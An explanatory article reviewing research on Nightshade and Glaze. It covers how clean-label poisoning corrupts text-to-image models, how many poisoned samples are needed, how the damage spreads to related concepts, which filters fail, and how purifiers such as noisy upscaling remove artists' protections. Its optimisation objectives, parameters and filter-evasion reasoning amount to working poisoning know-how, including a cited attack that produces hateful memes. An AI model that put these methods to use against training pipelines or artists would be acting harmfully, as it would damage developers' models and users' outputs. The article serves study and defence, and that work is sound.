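The simplest way to apply these ideas is a *dirty-label* attack, which uses plainly wrong captions. To attack "dog", the attacker might teach the model to produce cats instead. She collects captions that mention dogs but not cats and pictures that show cats but not dogs, then pairs them at random. In the team's tests, the attack took roughly 500 to 1,000 pairs, already far fewer than the old ratio required.

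The weakness of an attack that uses mislabelled pictures is that a program can spot the mismatch between image and caption. Shawn Shan, the first author, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that such pictures are "fairly easy to remove" because both people and many automated systems can recognise the error. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a later paper on poisoning image generators, also distinguishes conspicuous mismatches from *clean-label* attacks, where the caption and image look consistent, and puts Nightshade in the clean-label group.

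Dataset builders already run a suitable check when they filter image-caption pairs by CLIP score. *LAION-5B* (2022) gives cutoffs of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for pairs in other languages. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, gives a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M and reports that DataComp, another large public collection, kept only the top 30% of its pairs. The same study puts LAION-5B at 50 billion pairs before the CLIP filter, so such a filter discards most of the pairs a crawler collects. A photo of a cat captioned "a photo of a dog" will usually score lower than the same photo captioned correctly, and a strict threshold will remove many such pairs.

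Udandarao and colleagues found many captions that didn't match their pictures even in collections that had passed through the filter. A long caption that gets the beach, the sunset and the red collar right may score well enough to pass despite naming the wrong animal. Still, an attacker who depends on a few hundred samples can't lose most of them to the filter, and anyone who checks a plain mislabelled pair will see the mismatch.

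Dirty-label poison would be awkward for artists in any case, because they would have to describe their own work wrongly. An illustrator who labeled her dog paintings as something else would mislead both customers searching for them and blind visitors who rely on the ALT text.

### Feature collisions

The disguise that Nightshade uses comes from earlier work on classifiers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted to make a classifier misjudge one chosen picture without tampering with any labels. Suppose the chosen picture, t, shows a fish, and the attacker wants the classifier to call it a dog. She starts from an ordinary dog photo, b, and looks for a picture x that minimises

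‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the picture's position in the classifier's feature space. The first term moves the features towards the fish. The second keeps the pixels close to the dog photo, and β sets how much that matters. The result looks like a dog, so an honest person labels it "dog". When the classifier learns to accept that label, it tends to start calling the nearby fish a dog too.

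Shafahi and colleagues took a network that could already extract features from photos and retrained only its last layer, using 900 photos of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials. It became much harder when they retrained every layer of a different network, because training adjusted the early layers so that the poisoned picture's features matched its label again. They then needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

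Latent diffusion models resemble the easier case because developers normally train the encoder first and leave it fixed while the denoiser learns, so the encoder can't adjust to the poison. A picture of a dog that starts with the features of a cat keeps them throughout training.

### Turning a dog into a cat

Nightshade applies the same idea to a whole concept. The attacker needs a collection of ordinary captioned pictures, an open image generator, and a copy of an image encoder. To make a model produce cats when asked for dogs, the attacker follows these steps.

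The attacker first selects captions. A text encoder turns the word "dog" and each caption in the collection into points in a shared space, and the program ranks the captions by how close they are to the word. "A photo of a dog" ranks high, while "Sarah, her dog and the rest of the family at the county fair" ranks much lower because most of it concerns other things. The program keeps the 5,000 highest-ranked captions and randomly draws the required number from them, say 100, which makes it harder for a defender to repeat the procedure and find the same samples. Each caption comes with its own real photograph of a dog.

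Next the attacker makes *anchor images*, which show the destination concept. For the dog example, Shan and colleagues repeatedly gave a clean copy of SDXL the prompt "a photo of cat". If the destination is a style, the prompt asks for a painting in that style. The generated images have more similar features than downloaded photos of cats, which would vary as much as the dog photos do. This is because a generator given such a simple prompt tends to produce typical images, with one cat in the middle of the frame and little else.

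The program then pairs every dog photo with an anchor and computes a change to the photo's pixels, δ, by minimising

‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

Here x is the real photo of a dog, x + δ is the altered photo that the attacker will post, x_a is the anchor image of a cat, and F is the encoder. The first term is the squared distance in feature space between the altered photo and the anchor image.

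The second term is the same visibility limit that Glaze uses, which penalises the change only when its LPIPS score exceeds the budget p. The team set p to 0.07, slightly higher than Glaze's usual 0.05. Nightshade probably needs the higher value because it has to shift the picture's subject in feature space, not just its style.

The optimisation runs for 500 steps, as in Glaze. Each image took about 94 seconds on a graphics card, so 100 poisoned dogs would take just over two and a half hours. The program then pairs the altered photo with its original caption. The encoder represents the picture much as it would a cat, but the caption is still "dog", so a denoiser that trains on the pair lowers its error by associating the word with a cat's features.

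As with Glaze, the pixel changes don't make the poison more potent than a dirty-label attack, because even a perfect match of features would only make the disguised image as effective as an openly mislabelled cat. In practice, the limit on visible changes usually prevents a perfect match, so the disguised sample should be somewhat weaker than the undisguised one. Nightshade's extra potency has to come from the choice of captions and anchors. An attacker who didn't mind being caught could, in principle, do at least as well by posting the generated cat images with dog captions and no disguise.

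### Why the picture and the caption still look right

MediaNama (2024) quotes the Nightshade team's example of a cow in a green field. A person sees the cow almost unchanged, but a model processes the altered picture as a large leather purse lying in the grass. In the dog example, a faint texture spread across the dog's coat and the lawn behind it hardly affects the LPIPS score, but it can shift the encoder's output a long way because the program has chosen every detail for that purpose. Random noise of the same strength would shift the output much less.

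*CAT* (2025), a study of cloaks against latent diffusion models, checked this by passing pictures through the encoder and then straight back through the decoder, which should return an ordinary picture looking much the same. The study found that protective changes distorted the encoder's representation of a picture, and it identifies this distortion as a key reason such changes work.

The encoder also seems to be much easier to mislead than the denoiser. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) tested this by adapting Anti-DreamBooth to bypass the encoder and alter the compressed representation directly, which made the attack significantly weaker. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) reports that all the existing methods it tried failed against diffusion models that work directly on pixels, without such an encoder.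 That result is hard to reconcile with Shan and colleagues' report that Nightshade succeeded in their tests against DeepFloyd, which also works directly on pixels.

The caption accurately describes the photo as its owner posted it, so a person who compares the two finds a dog in both. A CLIP filter is also likely to accept the pair, because CLIP's image encoder is a different network from the one Nightshade misleads. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two pictures close together in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. The altered dog picture can therefore be close to cat pictures in the generator's feature space and still be close to dog pictures in CLIP's. Shan and colleagues found that filtering by how well caption and image matched worked much better against mislabelled pairs than against Nightshade's.

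The difference between encoders can also make the attack fail. If a company has trained its own encoder, a picture that Stable Diffusion's encoder encodes as a cat may still be encoded as a dog by the company's, which leaves the company with a useful photo and an accurate caption. Nightshade works only if the two encoders are different enough from CLIP for the pictures to pass the filter and similar enough to each other for the poison to carry over. Pictures that pass a caption check can still be detected in other ways. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed, a later program that looks for the pixel changes, identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy.

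### From the laboratory attack to the artist's tool

The attacker in the paper chooses the captions and photos that best suit the attack, but an artist wants to protect pictures she has already made. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the released program handles this by analysing each picture and suggesting a *poison tag*, a single word for its main subject, which the artist can correct. A picture of a girl in a forest should get "girl", for example, while a picture of Supergirl should get the more specific "supergirl". Nightshade attacks only one concept per image. The guide tells artists to put the tag in the ALT text, the caption or elsewhere near the picture, because the attack depends on both the word and the pixels.

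The tag also lets people who have never met contribute to the same attack. According to the guide, the strongest attack changes every image of a concept in the same way, such as making every car look like a cow to a model. If one artist's cars became cows and another's became teapots, the two sets of poisoned images would interfere with each other, much as Glaze's randomly chosen target styles do.

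Artists can also choose a lower intensity, which makes the changes harder to see and the poison weaker. The guide advises against announcing online that a picture contains Nightshade, since a developer could then easily filter the picture out. Without a suitable graphics card, a job should take about 20 minutes, but it can take up to five hours if other large programs are using the computer's memory.

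An illustrator's portfolio is still a less efficient source of poison than the samples selected in the laboratory. Her dragons may share the page with knights and castles, her captions may give only a title and a date, and the website may strip out the ALT text when she uploads the file. Each of these weakens the link between the word "dragon" and the wrong features, so doing the same damage would probably take more uploads from ordinary artists than the number of samples Shan and colleagues needed.

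## What Nightshade did to models in its authors' tests

In laboratory tests, Shan and colleagues needed only about 100 Nightshade images to make a generator draw the wrong thing when prompted for one concept. They controlled both the poison and the training, and the number needed depends heavily on how much clean data the model trains on at the same time.

### The models and the judges

The team tested four generators. It trained a small latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of captioned web images. To imitate continuous training at a company, it also updated three finished models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, each with 100,000 new pairs from LAION plus the poison.

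The team attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects, such as dogs and boats, and 30 art styles, such as cubism and anime. For each concept, the team picked a random replacement from the same group, so an object turned into another object and a style into another style. In the first tests, the attacker had a copy of the target model's encoder.

To score an attack, the team prompted the poisoned model for the targeted concept and had CLIP sort each image into one of the 121 concepts. The attack success rate is the share of images that CLIP put under any concept other than the requested one. For clean models, this rate was below 8%. The team also recruited 185 people online to rate how accurately the prompt described each image. Neither measure requires the model to draw the concept the attacker chose, so a model that produces a shapeless blur for "dog" counts as poisoned, as does one that draws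 a cat.

### From 50 samples to 200

Nightshade's success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned samples and above 84% on all four models with 200. Plain mislabelling needed 500 to 1,000 samples. Some of the images that CLIP still classified as correct were poor, such as a dog with six legs. The raters found only 40% of the images classified as correct usable at 25 poisoned samples and 20% at 50.

Longer prompts didn't help users get around the poison. A request for a dog in the Amazon rainforest, or for a dog in the style of Van Gogh, failed about as often as a request for just a dog. The attack also still succeeded 84% of the time after the team trained a poisoned model on another 200,000 clean pairs.

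An artist can't know which encoder a developer will use, so the team also computed poison with one model and used it to train another. The success rate was at least 72% in every combination, but some of these models have similar encoders. Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion have the same encoder, and SDXL has a retrained encoder of the same design, according to *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024). Poison that carries over from Stable Diffusion 2 to SDXL may not carry over to an encoder that a company built independently. However, similar encoders can't explain the success against DeepFloyd, which works directly on pixels.

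### Damage to related words

A user might try to avoid poison aimed at "dog" by typing "puppy" or "husky" instead. To see how far the damage spreads, the team poisoned SDXL and tested it on 2,000 concepts, grouped by their distance from the poisoned one in a text encoder's feature space. The table gives the average attack success rate in each group.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
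|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The five nearest concepts were damaged almost as much as the target. The great majority of concepts were at a distance of more than 9, and these came out no worse than in a clean model. Bleed-through also occurs from styles to objects. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled images for prompts requesting a dragon and a painting by Michael Whelan, an American fantasy illustrator, although neither prompt contains the word "fantasy".

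The damage spread beyond concepts that would usually be called related to the target. Ding and colleagues, from the laboratory that developed Nightshade, treat two concepts as unrelated when their distance is above 4.8, a threshold based on the distances between synonyms. By that standard, all 52 concepts in the group at distances from 6 to 9 are unrelated to the target, yet with 300 poison samples, more than half of the images generated for them were wrong.

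Because of bleed-through, a developer who discovers that "dog" is damaged can't solve the problem by blocking that one word. The poison also affects users who ask for something else, even if the artist only wanted to protect her own pictures of dragons.

Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, saw a similar spread with a different kind of attack. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) describes their attempt to make Stable Diffusion produce hateful memes in response to harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". With five poisoned samples, the outputs had recognisable features of the chosen meme, and with 20 they closely resembled it. The poison also affected prompts that the researchers had not targeted, and they identified conceptual similarity as an important cause. This spread is a drawback for their attacker because it makes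 the poisoning easier to notice.

### Poisoning many concepts at once

If many artists use Nightshade, they will attack many concepts at once. The team simulated this by poisoning randomly chosen concepts in SDXL with 100 samples each. They measured overall quality by *FID*, which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). They also recorded the average CLIP score between image and prompt (higher is better).

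| Model | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 15.0 | 0.33 |
| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 28.5 | 0.27 |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 39.6 | 0.24 |
| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 47.4 | 0.21 |
| AttnGAN, a much older generator | 35.5 | 0.26 |
| Random noise | 49.4 | 0.20 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL scored worse than AttnGAN, a generator from years before diffusion models became popular. With 500, its scores were close to those of pure noise.

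Bleed-through might explain much of this. The table of distances puts about 70 other concepts within 9 of each target. If the 250 poisoned concepts were spread evenly, an average concept among the 2,000 would therefore lie within 9 of about nine poisoned ones, each pulling it towards a different destination. (This is a rough calculation, not something the team measured.)

Ding and colleagues call the collapse *model implosion* and offer a more formal explanation. They looked at cross-attention, the part of the denoiser that links each word in the prompt to regions of the picture. After they poisoned "bird" to produce chandeliers, the attention map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier. Poisoning "fish" left the map for "bird" intact. When they poisoned hundreds of concepts, the maps turned into scattered noise, even for words they hadn't poisoned, such as "seashell" and "balloon".

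They treat learning as the task of matching two networks of points, one for texts and one for images, with the training pairs as the known matches. Their measure, *alignment difficulty*, has two parts. The feature part is larger when captions lie far from their own images in CLIP's shared space. The structure part is larger when captions that resemble each other have images that don't, or the reverse. The total is

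alignment difficulty = 0.8 × feature part + 0.2 × structure part

Ding and colleagues prove that the difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts. In one set of experiments with openly mislabelled pairs, it rose from 0.440 with no poison to 0.592 with 500 poisoned concepts. They also conjecture that a high difficulty makes a model implode, and they support this with experiments.

For these experiments, they fine-tuned existing models on 50,000 pairs and trained smaller ones from scratch on 150,000. Each poisoned concept made up 0.08% of the training data. The table shows the share of generated images that both matched the prompt and looked good, according to two automatic scores.

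| Concepts poisoned | Share of training data poisoned | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| 100 | 8% | 18% | 50% | 52% |
| 250 | 20% | 17% | 46% | 47% |
| 500 | 40% | 12% | 38% | 48% |

The damage was severe, but "implosion" describes Stable Diffusion 2.1 better than the other models, because many of its images were single blocks of colour. SDXL still produced an acceptable image more than a third of the time when 40% of its new training data was poisoned. The model trained from scratch got no worse between 250 and 500 poisoned concepts, although the alignment difficulty kept rising. Shan and colleagues claim that a moderate number of attacks can stop a model from generating images for any prompt, but this claim is stronger than these figures support.

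The table shows results for mislabelled pairs. Clean-label poison made with Nightshade's public code also caused implosion, but Ding and colleagues had to poison more concepts to do the same damage. They made their mislabelled images by prompting a generator with "a photo of" the destination, much as Nightshade's anchor images are made. The need to poison more concepts fits the expectation that Nightshade's disguise makes the poison somewhat less potent.

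The choice of concepts mattered less. When Ding and colleagues poisoned the 500 most frequent nouns, 38% of images for unpoisoned concepts were acceptable, compared with 39% when they poisoned 500 less popular nouns.

The Nightshade paper reports that existing defences against poisoning could neither hold off the collapse nor repair the model efficiently. It advises developers to go back to a copy of the model from before the attack. A company that keeps such copies would lose the money it spent on the update and the use of the new data, but not the model.

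### What "100 images" means

When Shan and colleagues varied the number of clean training images related to a concept, the number of poisoned images needed for a successful attack grew in proportion. On average, an attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as related clean ones.

The model trained from scratch had 2,260 training images related to an average concept. 2% of that is 45, close to the 50 samples that gave a success rate of 70–80%. If a developer trained a new base model on all 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, the attacker's samples would compete with far more images. The next table applies the 2% to three concepts, using the shares of related images that Shan and colleagues counted. The last column is a calculation, not an experimental result.

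| Concept | Share of related images | Related images | Poisoned images needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "alien" | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| "dragon" | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| "night" | 1.69% | 10.1 million | about 200,000 |

For "dragon", the attacker would need roughly 12,500 images, which is 125 times the advertised 100 but still only 0.002% of the training set. A large community of fantasy artists could produce that many, though getting them all into the training set would be harder. Poisoning "night" would take a much larger campaign.

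The calculation also assumes that the 2% holds at a scale nobody has tested. The set of dragon pictures in LAION-Aesthetic is about 276 times as large as the average set of related images in the small model's training data. A larger model might resist the poison better, or it might learn the false association more readily.

Two percent of the 986,000 images from which the three finished models had learned an average concept would be almost 20,000. Yet 50 to 200 poisoned samples were enough, because the team mixed them into an update of only 100,000 pairs. If about one picture in a thousand shows a dog, such an update contains about 100 clean dog pictures. Adding 100 poisoned samples would make half of the new "dog" pictures poisoned, and adding 200 would make it two thirds.

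The 2% relation can't be applied to the update alone either. For an update with 100 dog pictures, it would give two poisoned pictures, and nobody claims that two would be enough. The poison has to overcome some of what the model learned before the update, and Shan and colleagues' experiments don't show how the number of poisoned pictures needed grows with the size of the update.

Suppose a company updates its model with 100 million image-caption pairs, about 100,000 of which show dogs. An attacker would need 100,000 poisoned dog pictures if she had to match the proportions in the team's tests, which used one for every clean dog picture, but 2,000 if 2% of the number of clean ones were enough. Both figures are extrapolations.

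In the test of damage to the whole model, poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each took 25,000 images. Added to 100,000 clean pairs, these made up a fifth of the update. A fifth of a 100-million-pair update would be 20 million images. Nobody knows whether an attacker would need that many, but the test provides little evidence about models whose new training data contains a much smaller share of poison.

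These calculations don't change the main finding, that poison competes only with the data on its own concept. "Fewer than 100 images" fairly summarizes what Shan and colleagues did to SDXL in their own update, but it isn't an estimate of how many images artists would need to corrupt a commercial model.

### The filters the team tried

A developer who expects poison can look for it before training. Shan and colleagues tested several defences on the small model and on SDXL, using 300 poisoned samples per concept.

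One filter removes image-caption pairs on which a clean model makes an unusually large error, since poison works by causing such errors. When set to discard 10% of the clean data, it caught 47% of the poisoned samples, but the attack success rate fell by less than 5 percentage points. The filter does badly because ordinary web data contains many odd pictures and careless captions that also cause large errors. Some of the odd pictures are valuable because the model learns from them how to handle unusual requests.

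A filter that checks whether caption and image match caught 89% of openly mislabelled samples but only 47% of Nightshade's, and it again discarded 10% of the clean data. Removing the Nightshade samples it caught reduced the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

A developer could also watch for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept, but a threshold low enough to catch the poison would also flag many harmless changes. When the team compared pairs of random, unpoisoned samples of 500,000 from LAION, about 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30%. Adding 300 poisoned samples changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the concepts the team attacked in the small model. Looking for samples with unusual gradients also helped little.

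The last defence replaces every caption with one written by a program, in this case the open captioning model BLIP. BLIP usually recognised the dog in a poisoned dog picture and wrote "dog" in the new caption. This kept the poisoned picture paired with the word, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 points. New captions are much more effective against open mislabelling, because the program corrects the false caption. Nightshade's disguise is therefore more useful now that developers commonly write captions this way. But BLIP's captions are short and tend to name the main subject, as Nightshade's own selected captions do. A newer program that also describes the grass, the light and the collar might weaken the link between the word and the wrong features, but these tests didn't cover that.

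The team also made filtering harder by starting with so many poison samples. Catching 47% of 300 samples leaves 159, which is still more than enough in a small update. If the attacker had inserted only 100, the same filter would have left 53, and the success rate with that many was around 70–80%. That is still a successful attack, but starting with fewer samples would make it more vulnerable to a slightly better filter.

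Later detectors that learn to recognise the pixel changes do much better. The one in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) flagged 93.8% of Nightshade images. At that rate, about 19 of the 300 samples would go undetected.

### Replications and newer models

Most of the published evidence on Nightshade comes from the University of Chicago. A study by Ding and colleagues repeated the poisoning on more models and datasets, but it shares authors and code with the original project. No outside group appears to have published a full replication of the main experiments. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a paper on planting many backdoors in one generator, treats implosion as an established problem and looks for ways to prevent it. This suggests other researchers take the effect seriously, but the paper isn't a test of Nightshade.

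The team has published its research code, so anyone can try to replicate the results. The instructions in *nightshade release* recommend training with the original latent diffusion code. They advise against DreamBooth and LoRA, a method that uses less computing power and trains a small add-on to a model, because both are meant for small-scale fine-tuning. Home users mostly rely on these two methods, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a dozen Nightshade images and sees no damage hasn't refuted the paper. The code also differs from the program that artists download. Instead of using LPIPS, it limits how much each pixel can change, which makes the results more stable but the changes more visible. Success with the research code therefore doesn't prove that the artists' version works equally well.

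Transfer to unfamiliar models remains the weakest point. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) expect clean-label poison computed for one model to have little effect on others. This is hard to reconcile with the success rates of 72% and more in the Nightshade paper, especially since the two papers share several authors. Nightshade's four test models may have been more alike than the models an attacker would face today.

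Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking the captioning program instead of the generator's encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the generator. The attacker slightly changes the pixels in a photo of a statue so that the program describes a cat. The developer's software then attaches the false caption, and the generator learns to draw statues for "cat". *The Alignment Illusion* classes this as an indirect attack because the poison works through a component that prepares the training data.

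The program computes the change, δ, by minimising the distance between φ(x_r + δ) and φ(x_t), where φ is the captioning program's image encoder, x_r is the statue photo and x_t is a photo of a cat. It can change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The captions named the cat instead of the statue in 71–73% of cases on LAION pictures and in 89–93% on a second collection of detailed photographs.

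Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 pairs, with 125 poisoned samples for each of 25 concepts. One of the generators was FLUX, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs whose denoiser is a transformer, the type of network language models also use. The table lists how often the outputs failed to show the requested concept.

| Generator | Poison through the captioning program | Open mislabelling |
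|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

A clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed about 9% of the time, and as few as 25 poisoned samples per concept raised that to over 60%. FLUX's newer design did not protect it, as one would expect with an attack that uses pictures with plainly wrong captions. This doesn't show that Nightshade works on FLUX, because Nightshade has to mislead the generator's own encoder.

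The set-up again favours the attacker. The poisoned pairs for the 25 concepts, 3,125 in total, made up a quarter of the training data, and the team counted only samples that had already fooled the captioning program. Each picture has a 72% chance of fooling it, so an attacker would have to post about 174 pictures per concept to get 125 useful ones. Wu and colleagues also trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned samples per concept. The poison made up 2.5% of that data, and the failure rate was 97%.

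## Whether the perturbations can be removed

A cloak can mislead a model only if it is still in the picture when training starts, so trainers can try to remove or weaken it first. Researchers call this *purification*. The Glaze team found that simple methods, such as heavy JPEG compression, hardly helped a forger. Other researchers have since developed much more effective methods, and some of them argue that cloaks of this kind can never protect artists reliably.

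### Why moving first is a disadvantage

The argument is older than Glaze. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made it about photos cloaked against facial recognition, and Hönig and colleagues apply it to art. It has three premises:

1. The artist acts first. She has to cloak a picture before she knows which model or training method a forger will use.
2. She can't change the cloak on a copy that someone has already downloaded.
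3. The forger can use any method, including one that nobody has invented yet.

In style mimicry the artist acts first, because nobody can train on a picture she hasn't posted. With a base model, the order can also hurt the developer. If a company has already trained on Nightshade images, a removal tool released a year later won't repair the model, and the company would have to retrain it on cleaned pictures.

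An artist can't re-protect the copies that other people hold, but she can replace the files on her own website. In a note on the Glaze site, the team says it expects artists to update the tool and cloak their pictures again as new attacks appear. Replacing the files helps against anyone who downloads them later. It also helps with some public datasets. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, so a developer who follows a link today gets the current file. But an internet archive may still have the old version, as Hönig and colleagues point out, and a forger needs only about 20 pictures.

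Even if all three premises are true, cloaks will fail only if some method can remove them and leave the style intact, without taking more effort or money than the forger is willing to spend. Blurring a painting until only patches of colour are left would destroy any cloak, but it would leave nothing worth imitating. Only experiments can show whether better methods exist.

### What a purifier does

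A cloak's pixel changes are finely tuned to the encoder, so even a slight disturbance can spoil their effect. Simply adding noise or compressing the image partly works, but it leaves the picture speckled or blocky, and the forger's model learns those flaws.

Stronger purifiers use a generative model to repair that damage. They add enough noise to bury the cloak, and the model replaces the noise with detail it has learned from ordinary pictures. Those contain nothing like a cloak, so the cloak mostly disappears. However, the new detail is a guess, and it may not match the brushstrokes that make up an artist's style.

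Bochuan Cao and colleagues introduced IMPRESS, the first purifier made specifically for style cloaks, in 2023. They noticed that when a cloaked painting goes through Stable Diffusion's encoder and straight back through its decoder, the result differs more from the input than it does for a clean painting. IMPRESS therefore looks for a small change, δ, that minimises

‖(y + δ) − D(E(y + δ))‖²

where y is the cloaked painting, E is the encoder and D is the decoder. An LPIPS limit keeps δ faint. The method assumes that a picture which survives the round trip also has its original features back. That is plausible but not certain, because many pictures other than the original would survive the trip too.

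The Glaze team tested the IMPRESS code and was not convinced, as Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. Cao and colleagues had concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model can already imitate, so a forger could get a fair imitation even if the purifier did little. When the Glaze team tried IMPRESS on two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, they found many visible flaws in the imitations. IMPRESS also did badly on the smooth surfaces in paintings by two nineteenth-century Russian artists, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, and it blurred uncloaked pictures.

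They also object to the measure of success. Cao and colleagues had CLIP check whether an imitation belonged to the right genre, but CLIP will usually classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubist. This objection is sound, though it also counts against the CLIP figures in the first Glaze paper, where the artists' ratings agreed with those figures. The evidence for the remaining objections is thin because it consists of sample pictures that no independent raters assessed.

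The response also mentions a possible legal obstacle in Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. Whether that covers removing Glaze is an open question.

### Four purifiers against three cloaks

Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They used human judges and chose five historical artists and five living ones whose styles Stable Diffusion was unlikely to have learned well. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at the strongest settings. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures with a popular public script and generated images from ten prompts in each style. Every picture available to the forger was protected, which is the best case for the artist.

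They compared training directly on the cloaked pictures with four kinds of purification:

- *Gaussian noising* only adds random noise.
- *DiffPure* adds noise and has an image generator, here SDXL, redraw the picture from it.
- *Noisy upscaling* adds noise and then runs a program that enlarges pictures. The Glaze team had tested a similar method that compressed the pictures first, but the enlarging program magnified the flaws left by compression. It copes much better with random noise because its developers trained it on noisy pictures.
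- *IMPRESS++* is an extended version of IMPRESS and the only one of the four that needs access to the model's internals.

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared two imitations of the same artist side by side, one from a model trained on cloaked pictures and one from a model trained on the originals. Five workers judged each pair for quality, and in a separate study five judged which image fitted the artist's style better. The table gives the share of votes for the imitation from cloaked pictures, first for quality and then for style. A share of 50% means the cloak made no difference that the workers could see, while a perfect cloak would score close to 0%.

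| Treatment of the cloaked pictures | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 22% |
| Gaussian noising | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% | 21% / 31% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% | 32% / 29% |
| DiffPure | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 27% / 31% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 44% |
| Best of the four for each image | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% | 57% / 52% |

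Noisy upscaling removed most of the protection that each of the three tools provided, though raters still preferred the imitations from uncloaked art somewhat more often. The last row overstates the forger's success because it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt from uncloaked art. But a real forger can also try several methods and keep the best picture.

The method worked about as well on living artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the Glaze team's main complaint about IMPRESS. The enlarging program it relies on was already available when Glaze came out, so Glaze was vulnerable from the start to forgers who could choose their own method.

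Results varied widely between artists. With Glaze and noisy upscaling, the purified imitation won 12% of the quality votes for one living artist and 56% for the Czech painter Alphonse Mucha. Each percentage is based on 50 votes, so small differences mean little. Hönig and colleagues found that purification worked worst for artists whom the model imitated badly even from uncloaked pictures, so some of the apparent protection went to artists who needed it least.

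### How much the fine-tuning script matters

Glaze did worse than its makers had reported, even when nobody purified the pictures. In their tests, about 6% of imitations made from cloaked art succeeded and about 4% of those made from uncloaked art failed, so at most 10% of the imitations from cloaked art could have beaten those from uncloaked art. The crowdworkers preferred the imitations from cloaked art in 22% of votes on quality and 31% on style.

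Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to the fine-tuning script. The script that the Glaze team shared with them used a different software library, different settings and a different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. On the work of the illustrator Stas Voloshin, the team's script produced clearly worse imitations even from uncloaked pictures, and poor imitation makes any cloak look effective.

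The direct comparison of the scripts covers only this one artist, and raters in the two studies answered different questions, so the script may not explain the whole gap. Still, an artist can't control which script a forger uses. If an ordinary public script happens to weaken the cloak, the forger doesn't even need to know that the picture is cloaked.

The study also lacked a panel of artists like the one in the Glaze study, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help show the weaknesses of a tool that protects artists. Crowdworkers may miss differences that a painter would notice. But the people who buy illustrations are often not painters either, and an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies these buyers.

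The main study also covered only one version of each tool. Hönig and colleagues later repeated parts of it with Glaze 2.0 and the second version of Mist. Noisy upscaling still produced good imitations, but they tried this only on Voloshin's cartoon style. They didn't test Nightshade.

### Glaze 2.1

The Glaze team responded in its note on the Glaze site, confirming that noisy upscaling badly weakened version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. It released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist the method. The team also argued that purification leaves the forger with a worse image. Noisy upscaling replaces many of the original pixels with guesses, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the artist's detail. The team found the loss worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures.

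This reply works well for a painter with rough, distinctive brushwork. The team concedes that it is much weaker for smooth, flat colours, especially in anime and cartoons, which base models can already imitate well. IMPRESS had the opposite weakness and did badly on smooth surfaces, at least in the team's own tests. A forger who can choose between purifiers may therefore find one that suits the style.

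The published evidence for version 2.1 consists mainly of sample images. The Glaze team made the first samples with its own version of the upscaler. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added results from it and acknowledged that it produced better pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the crowdworker study with 2.1. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a remover trained on 2.1 images, an early sign that the update won't stop every attacker. The newer version 2.2 changes little, as the announcement on Glaze's home page mentions only support for new Nvidia graphics cards.

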